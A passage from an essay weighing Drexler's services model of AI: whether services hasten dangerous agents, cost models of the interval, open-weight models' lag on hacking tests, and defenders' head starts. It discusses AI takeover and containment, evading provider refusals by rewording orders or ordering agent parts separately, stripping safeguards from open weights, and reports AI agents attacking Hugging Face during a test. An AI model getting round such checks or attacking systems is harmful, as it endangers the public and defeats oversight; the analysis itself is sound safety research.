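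Whether these products are unified agents depends on the property in question. They are general, some run all day, and they have the structure of a composed agent, but their goals are mostly errands that end, like the backlog. Drexler (2026) takes them as support for his view, arguing that "agentic" workflows organise task-focused behaviour and don't pursue goals of their own. Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, credits Drexler with expecting, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of services instead of one inscrutable independent agent.

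That is a fair description of what most customers buy, but they could also give the same product an open-ended goal. A user can type "make as much money as possible" into the same box as "clear my backlog", and the product needs no redesign to start on either. Ordinary customers who want errands done are paying companies to develop nearly everything a reckless client would need, so an open-ended agent doesn't require a market of its own.

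Drexler's 2023 judgement that people would probably develop AGI agents anyway already allowed for this.

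## Whether the services path delays agents or brings them forward

On the services path, most AI takes the form of services. Once good development services exist, somebody will probably want an agent and may well be able to afford one. That doesn't make the services path a mistake, because people might have built agents anyway, perhaps sooner. Arguments about timing tend to mix the question of whether the services path delays the first dangerous agent with the question of how long after capable development services arrive that agent appears.

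Development services could arrive before dangerous agents, as Drexler expects, and still bring those agents forward. Suppose that somebody would build the first dangerous agent in 2045 without services, but that capable services arrive in 2035 and somebody uses them to build the agent in 2036. The agent then arrives nine years earlier than it would have, and only one year after the services. These dates are invented, and others would give different combinations of order and timing.

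| Capable services | First dangerous agent | Compared with 2045 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 2036 | 9 years sooner | 1 year |
| 2035 | 2044 | 1 year sooner | 9 years |
| 2035 | 2050 | 5 years later | 15 years |
| 2049 | 2050 | 5 years later | 1 year |

It isn't always safer for agents to arrive later. If people need advanced services to build good defences, an agent in 2044 after nine years of such services might do less harm than one in 2050 after a single year. If safety depends more on slow work such as treaties, the later date is better. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* also separates the arrival date from the speed of improvement, and suggests that early but gradual progress might be the safest combination.

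The date agents arrive and the gap between services and agents may still be linked. In the 2019 discussion of Ngo's comments on CAIS, one commenter predicted that AI services could automate over 75 percent of cognitively difficult jobs within 75 percent of the time until a single superhuman system arrived. A job counted if, for example, a public service let an equally skilled person do it in under a quarter of the time. If the superhuman system arrived in 2045, 26 years after the prediction, services would have to reach that point by mid-2038, leaving a gap of about six and a half years. If it arrived in 2031, they would have to reach it by 2028, leaving three years. On this view, anything that brings agents forward also shortens the gap. The prediction concerns jobs in general, though, and development services could mature earlier or later than the average.

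### Money, prizes and the value of an agent

The simplest argument for delay, made by a commenter on Shah's summary, is that every research dollar or PhD researcher devoted to a bounded service is one not devoted to an unbounded agent.

The argument that services delay agents by diverting effort works if the amount of money is fixed, but services earn money and attract more investment. Suppose investors would put $4 billion a year into AI research if it could lead only to agents, and $40 billion if it also produced services they could sell. The services path would then leave less for agents only if less than a tenth of the $40 billion paid for things an agent can use. More generally, if services multiply total spending by *g*, and a share *u* of that spending is useful for agents, diverting effort delays agents only when *u* × *g* is less than 1. Planning, memory and tool use are valuable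 in services too, so *u* is unlikely to be tiny. The argument is much stronger if investors would otherwise have spent the same $40 billion directly on agents.

The same commenter thought services would make the race to build the first agent less urgent, because the winner might win everything at once in a world without services but would have to wait in a world full of capable ones.

Drexler's report supports part of this, since an agent surrounded by capable systems has less of an advantage. But Drexler also says in section 34 that a race could get worse, because wide gaps could open between competing groups if progress accelerates steeply and depends on proprietary tools. Developers might then gain less from building the first agent but more from building the first excellent development service. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* similarly argues that today's companies stand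 to gain a decisive advantage by automating AI research first, and so have major incentives to take people out of the process. Even a company with no interest in building an agent would then hurry to develop the services that make agents cheap to build.

The better argument for delay is that an agent is worth less when services already do the work. Drexler describes a future in which agents have "relatively low marginal instrumental value" and come after services have been applied to many problems. A company might pay $10 million for an agent that does something otherwise impossible, but only $100,000 for one that saves its managers some meetings. If agents still cost $1 million, the company would buy only the first. This lower value is less likely to deter somebody who wants an agent for its own sake or hopes to dominate others, and the delay ends once anyone builds a dangerous agent.

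The commenter who expected a delay also saw two ways the services path could backfire. If services make AI look safe, funders might put less money into safety research. And if one superintelligent service coordinates all the others, building a unified agent might only require converting that service into one. Shah, who expects unified agents to outperform services in the end, answered that this wasn't a reason to avoid the services path. He found the strategic question hard and had no strong opinion on it.

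### Shared advances

Drexler himself concedes that services would lower the barriers to agents, which supports the case that they would bring agents forward. He argues that the technology behind a self-improving agent could automate AI development instead, but technology that automates AI development could also be used to build such an agent. A developer who improves the services is therefore also building much of what others would need to make an agent.

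Large general models strengthen this connection. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 essay, argues that Drexler's report suggested a world in which developers train a separate model for each task. In the essay's invented example, automating each task this way costs $1 trillion, so companies start with the most profitable tasks and take a long time to reach the rest. Alternatively, they could spend $999 billion on one general model and then $1 billion adapting it to each task. Automating a hundred tasks would cost $100 trillion with separate models and about $1.1 trillion with the general model.

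The essay is about jobs, but its cost argument also applies to agents. If running a project without supervision is one more task the general model can be adapted to, an agent's builder pays only for the adaptation, because sales of translation and legal advice have already paid for the general model. Some specialisation would survive because smaller models are cheaper to run, and the essay expects companies to compress a translation model as far as they can. The compressed translator would be a poor starting point for an agent, but the general model it was made from would still exist.

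Drexler's later writing also weakens the idea that complexity will hold agents back. In *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, he says that few groups attempt the laborious work of integrating many components into powerful systems, but that barriers to implementation are shrinking as AI automates its own development. He concludes that people should think more about what to build first. This is sensible advice for someone choosing between defences and other products. But the shrinking barriers also make it less safe to rely on the difficulty of integration to delay agents, because building an agent is largely a matter of integrating components.

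Shah thought services could become superhuman without anyone discovering a single, general learning method. They could specialise more than people do, pool experience from many systems, and use larger models with more computing power. People might still learn from fewer examples, in which case an agent that had to master an unfamiliar job quickly would lack an important ability, however good the services were. But services might also produce the learning method that such an agent needs.

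Shah granted that the situation would change if somebody found a general method that learned at least as efficiently as people. He predicted that somebody would then build an agent, since it could bring large economic benefits that services had not already provided. Automated research makes such a discovery more likely, because it can test more ideas. But a human researcher might also find the method before capable development services exist. The agent would then be built without those services, and the period of preparation might never begin.

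*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* draws the lesson from Drexler's work that the path to big impacts may bypass what seems to be a hard bottleneck. This could be true of agents, since a builder who can't find an efficient general learner might get an adequate agent from a large general model, a written record and a lot of computing power.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo argued that whichever route people take, once they can build unified agents with unbounded goals, such agents will eventually overtake a collection of services, because their internal structure is more efficient and they put more effort into improving themselves. Even if he is right, that could be decades away, so his argument doesn't settle either question about timing.

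### A toy model of the interval

Suppose the clock starts when capable development services arrive. At that moment a dangerous agent has an added cost of *C*, which then halves every *h* months. After *t* months the added cost is *C* × 2^(−*t*/*h*). A builder with a budget of *B* can act once the cost has fallen to *B*, which takes

*t* = *h* × log₂(*C*/*B*) months.

If *C*, the price of adapting a general model, is $1 billion (an invented figure), it must fall by a factor of 1,000, or halve about ten times, to reach $1 million.

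| Builder's budget | Halvings needed | Wait if *h* = 6 | Wait if *h* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0 | None | None |
| $100 million | 3.3 | 20 months | 10 months |
| $1 million | 10 | 60 months | 30 months |
| $10,000 | 16.6 | 100 months | 50 months |

The interval depends on the richest builder who is willing to make a dangerous agent. If a government with $1 billion wants one, it can order it on the first day, and the five-year wait for a builder with $1 million doesn't affect the interval. Poorer builders still matter because there are many more of them, so the chance that at least one is willing rises as the cost falls.

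Drexler's argument about complexity is weakened because the wait grows only with the logarithm of an agent's cost. If an agent is ten times as expensive as expected, a builder waits another 3.3 halvings, or 20 months when *h* is six months. A thousandfold error adds only five years. But halving *h* halves every wait, so the speed at which the cost falls matters more than the accuracy of the first estimate.

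Nobody has measured *h* for dangerous agents. Gundlach's group found that the price of running models at a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten a year, which would give an *h* of about 3.6 to 5.2 months. The cost of building an agent may not fall at the same rate, so this only suggests that three and six months aren't absurd values.

In this model, if an agent would have arrived in 2045 without services and services arrive in 2035, the services path delays the agent only if the wait for the added cost to fall exceeds ten years. The added cost halves every six months, so ten years allows 20 halvings, and the initial added cost would have to exceed about a million times the builder's budget. For a builder with $1 million, that is about $1 trillion. Cost alone would therefore rarely cause a delay in this example, mainly because services arrive ten years before the agent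 would have. If they arrived in 2043, there would be time for only four halvings, so an initial added cost of more than 16 times the budget would cause a delay.

A fixed *h* is probably unrealistic. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from empirical evidence that if AI automates AI research, so that each improvement helps produce the next, this feedback could overcome diminishing returns and speed up progress significantly. If so, *h* might shrink over time. Suppose the first halving takes six months and each one takes 20 percent less time than the one before. Ten halvings then take about 27 months instead of 60. However many halvings are needed, the total stays under 30 months, so a higher starting cost would add little delay.

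Diminishing returns could instead make each halving slower than the last. If each takes 20 percent longer than the one before, the same ten halvings take about 13 years. Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about which outcome to expect. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers see signs of rapid acceleration in the current use of AI for research, while others see an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

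Falling demand is missing from the formula but easy to add. Suppose that as services improve, the amount the builder is willing to spend on an agent halves every *d* months. The wait becomes

*t* = log₂(*C*/*B*) ÷ (1/*h* − 1/*d*).

With *h* at six months and *d* at twelve, the builder with $1 million waits 120 months, twice as long as before. With *h* at three months, falling demand adds only ten months to a wait of 30. If demand falls as fast as cost, the builder never acts. Drexler's argument about low value would rule out agents only if demand fell this fast even among the most determined builders, whose demand is probably the least sensitive to how good the services are.

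Developers' restraint is harder to include in this calculation, because a refusal isn't a price. If every developer turned down the order, even a rich builder could wait indefinitely. If the refusals only forced the builder to train a model from scratch, they would raise *C*, and a thousandfold increase would mean waiting for the cost to halve about ten more times.

Another assumption in the model is that costs fall smoothly. If an essential idea is missing, building an agent might be practically impossible at any price for years, then become far cheaper within a week once someone finds the idea. Some costs, such as electricity, won't keep halving, while budgets may grow as services make their owners richer. Better defences may also keep raising the level of ability that a builder's agent must reach to be dangerous.

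### From text to long-running agents, 2019 to 2026

The history since Drexler's report roughly follows the order he described. OpenAI began selling access to its language model GPT-3 in 2020 through an interface that took in text and returned text. ChatGPT followed in late 2022. During 2023 developers increasingly connected these models to tools such as search engines and programs that run code. In 2025 companies began selling agents that could work on long jobs, and by early 2026 enthusiasts were leaving them running all day.

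The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo anticipated much of this. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he recalls thinking that once a model predicts text well, the obvious next step is to train it to generate text, which gives you a chatbot. Developers would then train it to make progress by writing longer "notes to self" and searching the web, and later build frameworks in which several agents call on one another and review one another's work. In his account, each stage follows naturally from the last, and none requires a separate project to invent an agent.

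Product history supports this fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic sold models as services before selling agents built on their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the more powerful agents that have appeared since January 2025 to advances in how developers combine models with tools.

AI services also seem to be helping to supply the parts for agents. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) counted publicly available tools that let agents read data or take actions. The number rose from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. Developers distribute these tools in packages called servers, and the share of new servers with evidence of AI co-authorship rose from 6 to 62 percent over the same period. General-purpose tools that give an agent access to unconstrained environments rose from 41 to 50 percent of downloads. Most of the tools support software development,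 and a download doesn't show that anyone built a capable agent. Still, the figures are consistent with a lower barrier to building agents, because AI services for writing software help produce many of the tools that agents use.

In the 2023 discussion of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, one participant argued that companies sold language models as services for business reasons, not because of what the models were, and that things were "trending in the agent direction". The essay's author replied that GPT-4 was a bounded service, exactly as Drexler had described, and that nobody had seen collections of GPT-4s coordinating. They considered making a bet and checking again in two years. The first participant was right about where the products were heading, and the author's point about coordination no longer held after OpenAI's agents cooperated in July 2026. But most customers still buy help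 with tasks that end, so Drexler's description of the market has held up better than the distinction between the underlying systems.

The history also suggests that people add a loop to a new model within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Auto-GPT, an open-ended program built on it, appeared the same month but was nearly useless. Useful agents took much longer, and some kinds arrived before others. Newport reports in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that agents outside programming fell far short of expectations that year. In one case, ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. A loop around a good model can therefore remain a poor agent for a couple of years.

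Those two years don't measure the interval between services and agents. The models improved throughout, so by the time agents worked well, the available services were far better too. Also, no service in 2023 was a highly capable development service, so Drexler's period of preparation had not begun.

Even the date of the first agents depends on the definition. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) notes that there is no agreed definition of an agentic tool, and that the agents built into programmers' editors were designed to work with a person involved, unlike fully autonomous systems. The first agents could date to 2023 if systems are classified by their structure, or to two or three years later if an agent must work unsupervised for long periods.

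### What the record can't settle

Whether services delayed agents depends on what people would have built instead. A serious alternative in 2019 was training agents through trial and error in simulated worlds. Ngo wrote that many machine learning researchers expected this route to lead to superhuman AI. If it would have produced a dangerous agent by 2030, the turn to language models and commercial services may have delayed one by drawing researchers away. If it would have stalled, services probably brought agents forward by funding large general models. Sales figures and download counts are consistent with either possibility.

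Whether services delay agents depends on what we compare them with. They are likely to delay agents compared with a well-funded effort to build agents directly, especially if services satisfy most of the demand and an important idea is still missing. But if the alternative is a world in which AI research has little to sell and remains small, services are likely to bring agents forward. That world seems closer to what would have happened without services, because commercial success has brought so much money into the field, though this is a judgement about a history that didn't happen.

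*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI that automates research would still fall well short of general superintelligence. If so, the interval could be long, because development services would have to improve for some time before they could produce an agent powerful enough to be dangerous. In the 2023 essay on Drexler's model, the author guessed that a system able to automate almost everything people do would need between a hundred thousand and ten billion times as much training computation as one barely general enough to automate a few valuable tasks. If the lower figure is right, the author expects a fast transition.

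An older model by Davidson gives a sense of what "fast" might mean. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, it predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year. The interval could be several years or only a few months, depending on when in those four years development services become highly capable.

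Drexler has a reason to expect some interval in any case. He argues that in the classic takeover story, a machine becomes good at building AI before it becomes superhuman at understanding the world and planning to seize control, so developers would have a powerful AI builder at an earlier and safer stage. Language models, however, acquired broad knowledge of the world first, and their ability to do AI research came later and is still uneven. By the time such a model is an excellent builder, it may already have most of the other abilities an agent needs.

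The companies' plans could shorten the interval further. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, written in early 2026, predicts that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading American AI laboratory will grow from thousands of people to hundreds of thousands of workers, nearly all of them AI systems working to make AI more capable. A laboratory could organise that work as a series of bounded jobs. If it instead lets the systems choose their own projects and run indefinitely, its development service is a composed agent. The first highly capable development service could then also be the first dangerous agent, in which case the interval would be zero.

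## Whether defences could be ready first

If the world has already prepared for dangerous agents when they appear, it may not matter much that services made them cheap to build. Drexler makes this case in section 32 of his report, arguing that highly capable services can exist before agents do and that people can use those services to strengthen defences. If they can do so unopposed, before any dangerous agent exists, the defences can become very strong. They can then contain later agents, even superintelligent ones whose goals conflict with ours.

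In Drexler's plan, preparation starts with a design contest between two groups of AI systems, a red team that invents attacks and a blue team that designs defences. They meet in simulations that make generous assumptions about what the attackers' technology can do but give the defenders far more resources, to find out what the defences need to win by a wide margin. Defenders then deploy the winning designs, with equipment and computing power to spare. After that, surveillance is used to maintain an estimate of the most physical harm that any untrusted actor could do, and security services step in before a threat develops.

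He wants these services to be purely defensive. Countries today often protect themselves with weapons that could also be used to attack, such as nuclear missiles, so one country's precautions alarm another and both keep arming. He also argues that nobody would first have to solve the problem of giving an agent good goals, because services could design and run a security policy.

Drexler calls this plan an abstract sketch and sets aside what people would want, fear and agree to. That is a large omission, because the plan involves watching everyone who might be dangerous and sometimes restricting what they can own. He expects crude security measures to need harsher restrictions than well-designed ones, which gives defenders another reason to want plenty of time.

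### Being capable and being ahead

To explain why a superintelligent agent would lose, Drexler distinguishes in section 31 between what a system can do and the advantage this gives it. Bostrom's "superpowers" include hacking, strategic planning and social manipulation, but he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. At most one agent can therefore have each superpower at a time. Drexler adds the term "supercapability" for an ability that is merely enormous by present standards. Any superintelligence has supercapabilities, but it has superpowers only if everyone else is far behind.

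Take a system that can break into any ordinary computer built in 2019. In 2019 it would have had a hacking superpower. In a world where similar systems have spent years finding and repairing flaws, it would have the same ability and might get nowhere. Drexler points out that some operating systems, such as seL4, already come with mathematical proofs of security. (The proofs cover the software, so a user can still give away a password.)

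He also expects defenders to have far more resources than any single agent. Any AI system is software that people can run many times for many purposes, so the rest of the world will have more AI capacity than any one system. Some of that capacity will be in capable systems that can monitor a suspicious one. A civilisation with superintelligent services could also gather enormous resources and use them for security. Suppose an agent controls 1 percent of the world's computing power and uses it three times as well as the services use theirs. If defenders commit a tenth of the other 99 percent, they have more than three times the agent's effective capacity.

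This arithmetic assumes that one unit of defence can stop one unit of attack. If stopping an attack takes ten times the resources of launching one, the agent in the example wins. Drexler also accepts that if automated AI research puts one developer far ahead, the lead could be decisive. An agent built by that developer might really have superpowers.

### If agents are stronger than services

The step about unopposed preparation is the weak one, because nothing in section 32 guarantees such a period. If Wei Dai is right, somebody could assemble an agent before the red and blue teams have finished their first round.

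Shah suggested replying that such an agent would not be much stronger than the services around it. Wei Dai pointed out that this reply would make section 32 unnecessary.

Shah thought Drexler wrote it anyway to answer critics. He had read earlier drafts, and he believed the early chapters gave Drexler's own model while the later ones mostly answered particular arguments. Several people, including Shah, had kept telling Drexler that agents would outperform services. On Shah's account, Drexler replied with a fallback argument that a prepared world can contain agents even if they turn out stronger.

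If Shah is right, Drexler has two separate answers to the objection. If agents are about as capable as services, the world needs no special preparation for them, and a short interval does no harm. The outcome depends on having enough time to prepare only if agents are much more capable. Shah offered the first answer on Drexler's behalf but did not believe it himself, because he thinks unified agents work better.

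If anyone can hire superintelligent services, criminals can too, and today's police forces couldn't cope with that. Much of the preparation needed against dangerous agents would therefore be necessary even if nobody built one. This helps Drexler's case in one way, because it gives governments and companies a reason to start on defence before anyone has seen such an agent.

If Ngo is right that unified agents will eventually overtake services, the defences also have to keep working after the agent arrives. Suppose defenders start with a thousand times the agent's capacity. If their capacity doubles every year and the agent's doubles every six months, their advantage halves each year and is gone after about ten years. A defence that only blocks attacks would work for about that long. One that also stops the agent from acquiring computers and factories could last much longer, which is why Drexler's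 emphasis on watching physical resources makes sense. But it would need a lot of cooperation. In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo warned against relying on global coordination to stop people from building unbounded agents, because he thinks people are generally bad at coordinating.

### The time defences take

The defences will be ready only if the interval is longer than the time people need to design, agree on and deploy them. Services won't shorten these stages equally. Suppose that without AI a defence would take four years to design, three to agree on and three to deploy. If services made design a hundred times faster, it would take about two weeks, but agreement and deployment would still take six years. Speeding up design further would save at most those two weeks.

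People could start on the slow stages of defence before highly capable development services exist. For example, governments can negotiate inspection rules, and hospitals can replace old computers. Even a half-finished defence programme might stop a weak agent.

Nobody can measure the interval yet, because it hasn't begun. The closest measurable quantity is how long open-weight models take to match the leading closed models, which developers keep on computers they control. Until an open-weight model matches a closed model's ability, the developer can let defenders use that ability and refuse everyone else. Afterwards, anyone with the hardware can run the open-weight model, remove its safeguards and put it in a loop.

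The lag could be longer or shorter than the interval. A developer or one of its customers could build a dangerous agent without waiting for open weights, or the open-weight models might still be too weak to make one.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the closed ones by four months on average. The gap was eight points on the index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

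For defence, hacking ability matters more than general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The tests were 70 short tasks, each covering a specific skill, and simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish. One network has about 20 machines, and attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

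On the short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. In the simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. In earlier tests, AISI found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

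Epoch's list of its own work, *Open-weight models*, includes later measurements.

| What the test measured | Date of publication | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
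| Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The tests differ too much to show a trend, but every estimate is well under a year. If the interval were this short, any defence that takes several years to agree on and deploy would come too late.

A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability if the leading models have just improved sharply. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at the time, significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that in a joint British and American test, a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. AISI had already cautioned that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will match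 the jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Attackers also save money by waiting. At list prices, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. An attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, cost $1.19 but didn't get as far.

### Why leaders stay ahead while abilities spread

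*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how abilities can spread without the leading developers losing their lead. When developers learn to train models more efficiently, more people can afford any given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect. The same improvement also lets every developer get better performance from their existing budget, which it calls the performance effect. The richest developer therefore reaches a new ability first, and has moved on to more advanced ones by the time a developer with a moderate budget reaches it.

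If better methods cut the cost of training a given ability by a factor of three each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach that ability about two years later. Some developers seem to catch up much faster. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, has an index score of 148.2, against 150.0 for GPT-5, which was released less than six months earlier. By Epoch's estimates, training Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computation as training GPT-5, though Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative.

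As well as economising, followers may be using distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Decoder suggests that distillation may help to explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. This would make sense if the stronger models refuse to answer questions about hacking, because the model being trained would have no such answers to learn from. Refusals would then slightly lengthen the lag for the abilities that matter most to defenders.

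The leading laboratories' advantage protects other people only where a stronger defender can block a weaker attacker. A hospital running old software is just as exposed to last year's hacking capabilities after those laboratories develop better ones. To protect the hospital, someone has to use the advantage to fix its software before the followers catch up.

### Head starts for defenders in 2026

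Two companies tried to get defences ready first in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too risky for general release. The initial partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, according to Fortune (2026), and roughly 40 more organisations got access because they build or maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

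By 22 May, Anthropic and its first 50 or so partners had already found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in publicly disclosed vulnerabilities after Mythos arrived.

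Repairs were much slower, especially in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with the model.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| Security researchers checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| They confirmed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
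| Anthropic reported a high or critical flaw to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers repaired it | 75 |

(The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic passed on unchecked because the maintainers preferred this.)

The last figure is low partly because maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public, and most of that time remained. Anthropic also thinks it missed some repairs in its count. But some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up, and a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average. Companies working on their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic product used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

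OpenAI began selling access to GPT-5.5 on 23 April, only 16 days after Glasswing began. AISI names GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview as the two models behind April's jump in hacking ability. The release didn't end the defenders' head start, because OpenAI still controlled who could use GPT-5.5 and could block dangerous requests, but it shows how little time one company's caution may give them. If AISI's estimate of four to seven months also held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026. That might be long enough to repair a browser, but many machines get updates late or never.

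Publishing a repair can even help attackers. Firefox is open source, so a repair can appear in its public code before users receive the update, and attackers can use the change to find the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Each attack required only one click from the victim. Users therefore remain at risk until they install the update, which is later than the figures for patches suggest.

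OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, works differently. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (10 August 2026) describes two levels of access for people and organisations that OpenAI has approved. Daybreak Blue gives them general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without the outer filters that block many requests about hacking. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security work. The newest of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95 percent of the requests in OpenAI's own test of advanced hacking tasks, compared with 2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol under Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that defenders had been complaining about refusals.

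Defenders can keep this kind of head start after the public gets the model, because the public version can still refuse requests to find flaws. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. An attacker could have combined them to get past one of the browser's protections, and Google has issued a fix. OpenAI also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, but in August it was still working with others to disclose and repair them.

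OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, was more dangerous. Axios reports that OpenAI had delayed its release days earlier, after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. When OpenAI launched it on 3 September, Daybreak customers got it first, followed by a select group and then the general public, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A staged launch like this probably gives defenders a shorter head start than Anthropic gave its partners, unless OpenAI keeps blocking dangerous requests after the general release.

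Human attackers were already at work during both programmes, so neither was really unopposed preparation. The tools were also risky in themselves, and defenders who prepare with powerful services have to make sure they don't cause an attack in the process. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during a test of how well they could exploit software, which is the sort of exercise Drexler wants the red team to carry out. OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with fewer safeguards bring extra risks from misuse and misalignment. It now runs one of its main tests of this kind in isolated, specially secured environments with strict monitoring.

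### Defence outside software

AISI says its results support no inferences about other abilities, and several features of software are reasons to take that seriously. Attackers and defenders need the same skill, because finding a flaw is most of the work in an attack and a large part of the work in a repair. A repair also takes almost no effort to copy, and its designers can test it in minutes.

Biology has almost none of these advantages. Discovering how a virus could evade immunity does not produce a vaccine. Even a perfect vaccine design would need trials, factories and people willing to take it, so it could not be deployed overnight like a software update. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models already outperform PhD-level experts at two relevant tasks, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the laboratory. If a biological defence takes three years to deploy,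 a lead of four to seven months covers only the beginning of the work.

Someone planning a biological attack also needs materials, equipment and somewhere to work, which Drexler's surveillance is designed to find. A hacker needs little more than a computer. The lag in publishing a model might therefore matter less in biology, since someone who has the model still has to make the weapon. Defenders could use that extra time, but a mistake could do much more harm. A company can often restore its files from a backup after an attack, while a pandemic kills people before anyone has identified the source.

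Defence against persuasion is harder to fit into Drexler's scheme. The surveillance in it is meant to detect physical threats, and an agent that works by convincing people may never need to own anything suspicious. There is no agreed description of the weakness such an agent would exploit, let alone a fix, and a government that tried to protect its citizens from persuasion could easily do harm itself.

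The biggest difference may be that Drexler's physical defences would require rival governments to agree. Mozilla could repair Firefox without asking anyone, and the Glasswing partners mostly worked on software they already controlled. The governments would have to accept inspection of their laboratories and data centres, and perhaps limits on what they build there. They could use advanced services to propose terms and help check compliance, but they would still have to trust the arrangement enough to sign it.

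## What restraint would have to cover

In section 12.10 of his report, Drexler expects somebody to build AGI "unless actively prevented". He doesn't explain there who would prevent it or how. In section 14.5, on people who use AI services to do harm, he only calls for studying "novel policy options". The restraint premise is that nothing effective stops people from getting an agent, so to test it we have to work out what effective prevention would involve.

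Clients can order a whole agent, order its parts separately, rent a general model and write the agent loop themselves, or download an open-weight model and do all the work themselves. Blocking one route may only send them to another. Thousands of actors are able to do this and at least one is likely to try, so the restraint has to work on nearly all of them.

A shop owner with $40,000 might ask a development service for an agent that will make as much money as possible. He means no harm, but he wants the agent to start businesses, trade and sign up suppliers in his name, indefinitely and without consulting him. The service could refuse him, someone could check his identity, an inspector could examine the finished agent, the owners of chips and model weights could withhold them, or a law or treaty could forbid the project.

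### A refusal

The service reads the order, compares it with the provider's policy and declines. It could also offer a bounded substitute, such as a system that proposes a plan each week and carries out whatever the owner approves. Drexler expects development services to ask clients what they want anyway, so the provider would learn the purpose of most orders with little extra effort.

A provider could also deliver a weaker product. Drexler lists ways to constrain a system even when nobody understands its internal workings. Developers can restrict the information it receives, limit its size, control what it keeps from one job to the next, and train it on a narrow curriculum. An agent that kept nothing between jobs would struggle to carry out a long plan. But the owner could give it a file to write in, so this memory limit works only while the provider controls the scaffold.

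If a provider refuses to build autonomous general agents, the refusal affects only its own clients, and only when its service recognises what they are ordering. A shop owner could order one system that ranks business opportunities and another that carries out written instructions using a browser and a bank account, then join them with a short program of his own. Plenty of ordinary businesses would buy either system, so the service might not recognise that he was ordering the parts of an agent.

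He could also reword the original order. If the service catches 95 percent of such orders and each attempt is independent, he has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and a sensible provider would close his account after the first few. But he could then open another account, so how well refusals work depends on how well the provider can identify its customers.

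### A check on the customer

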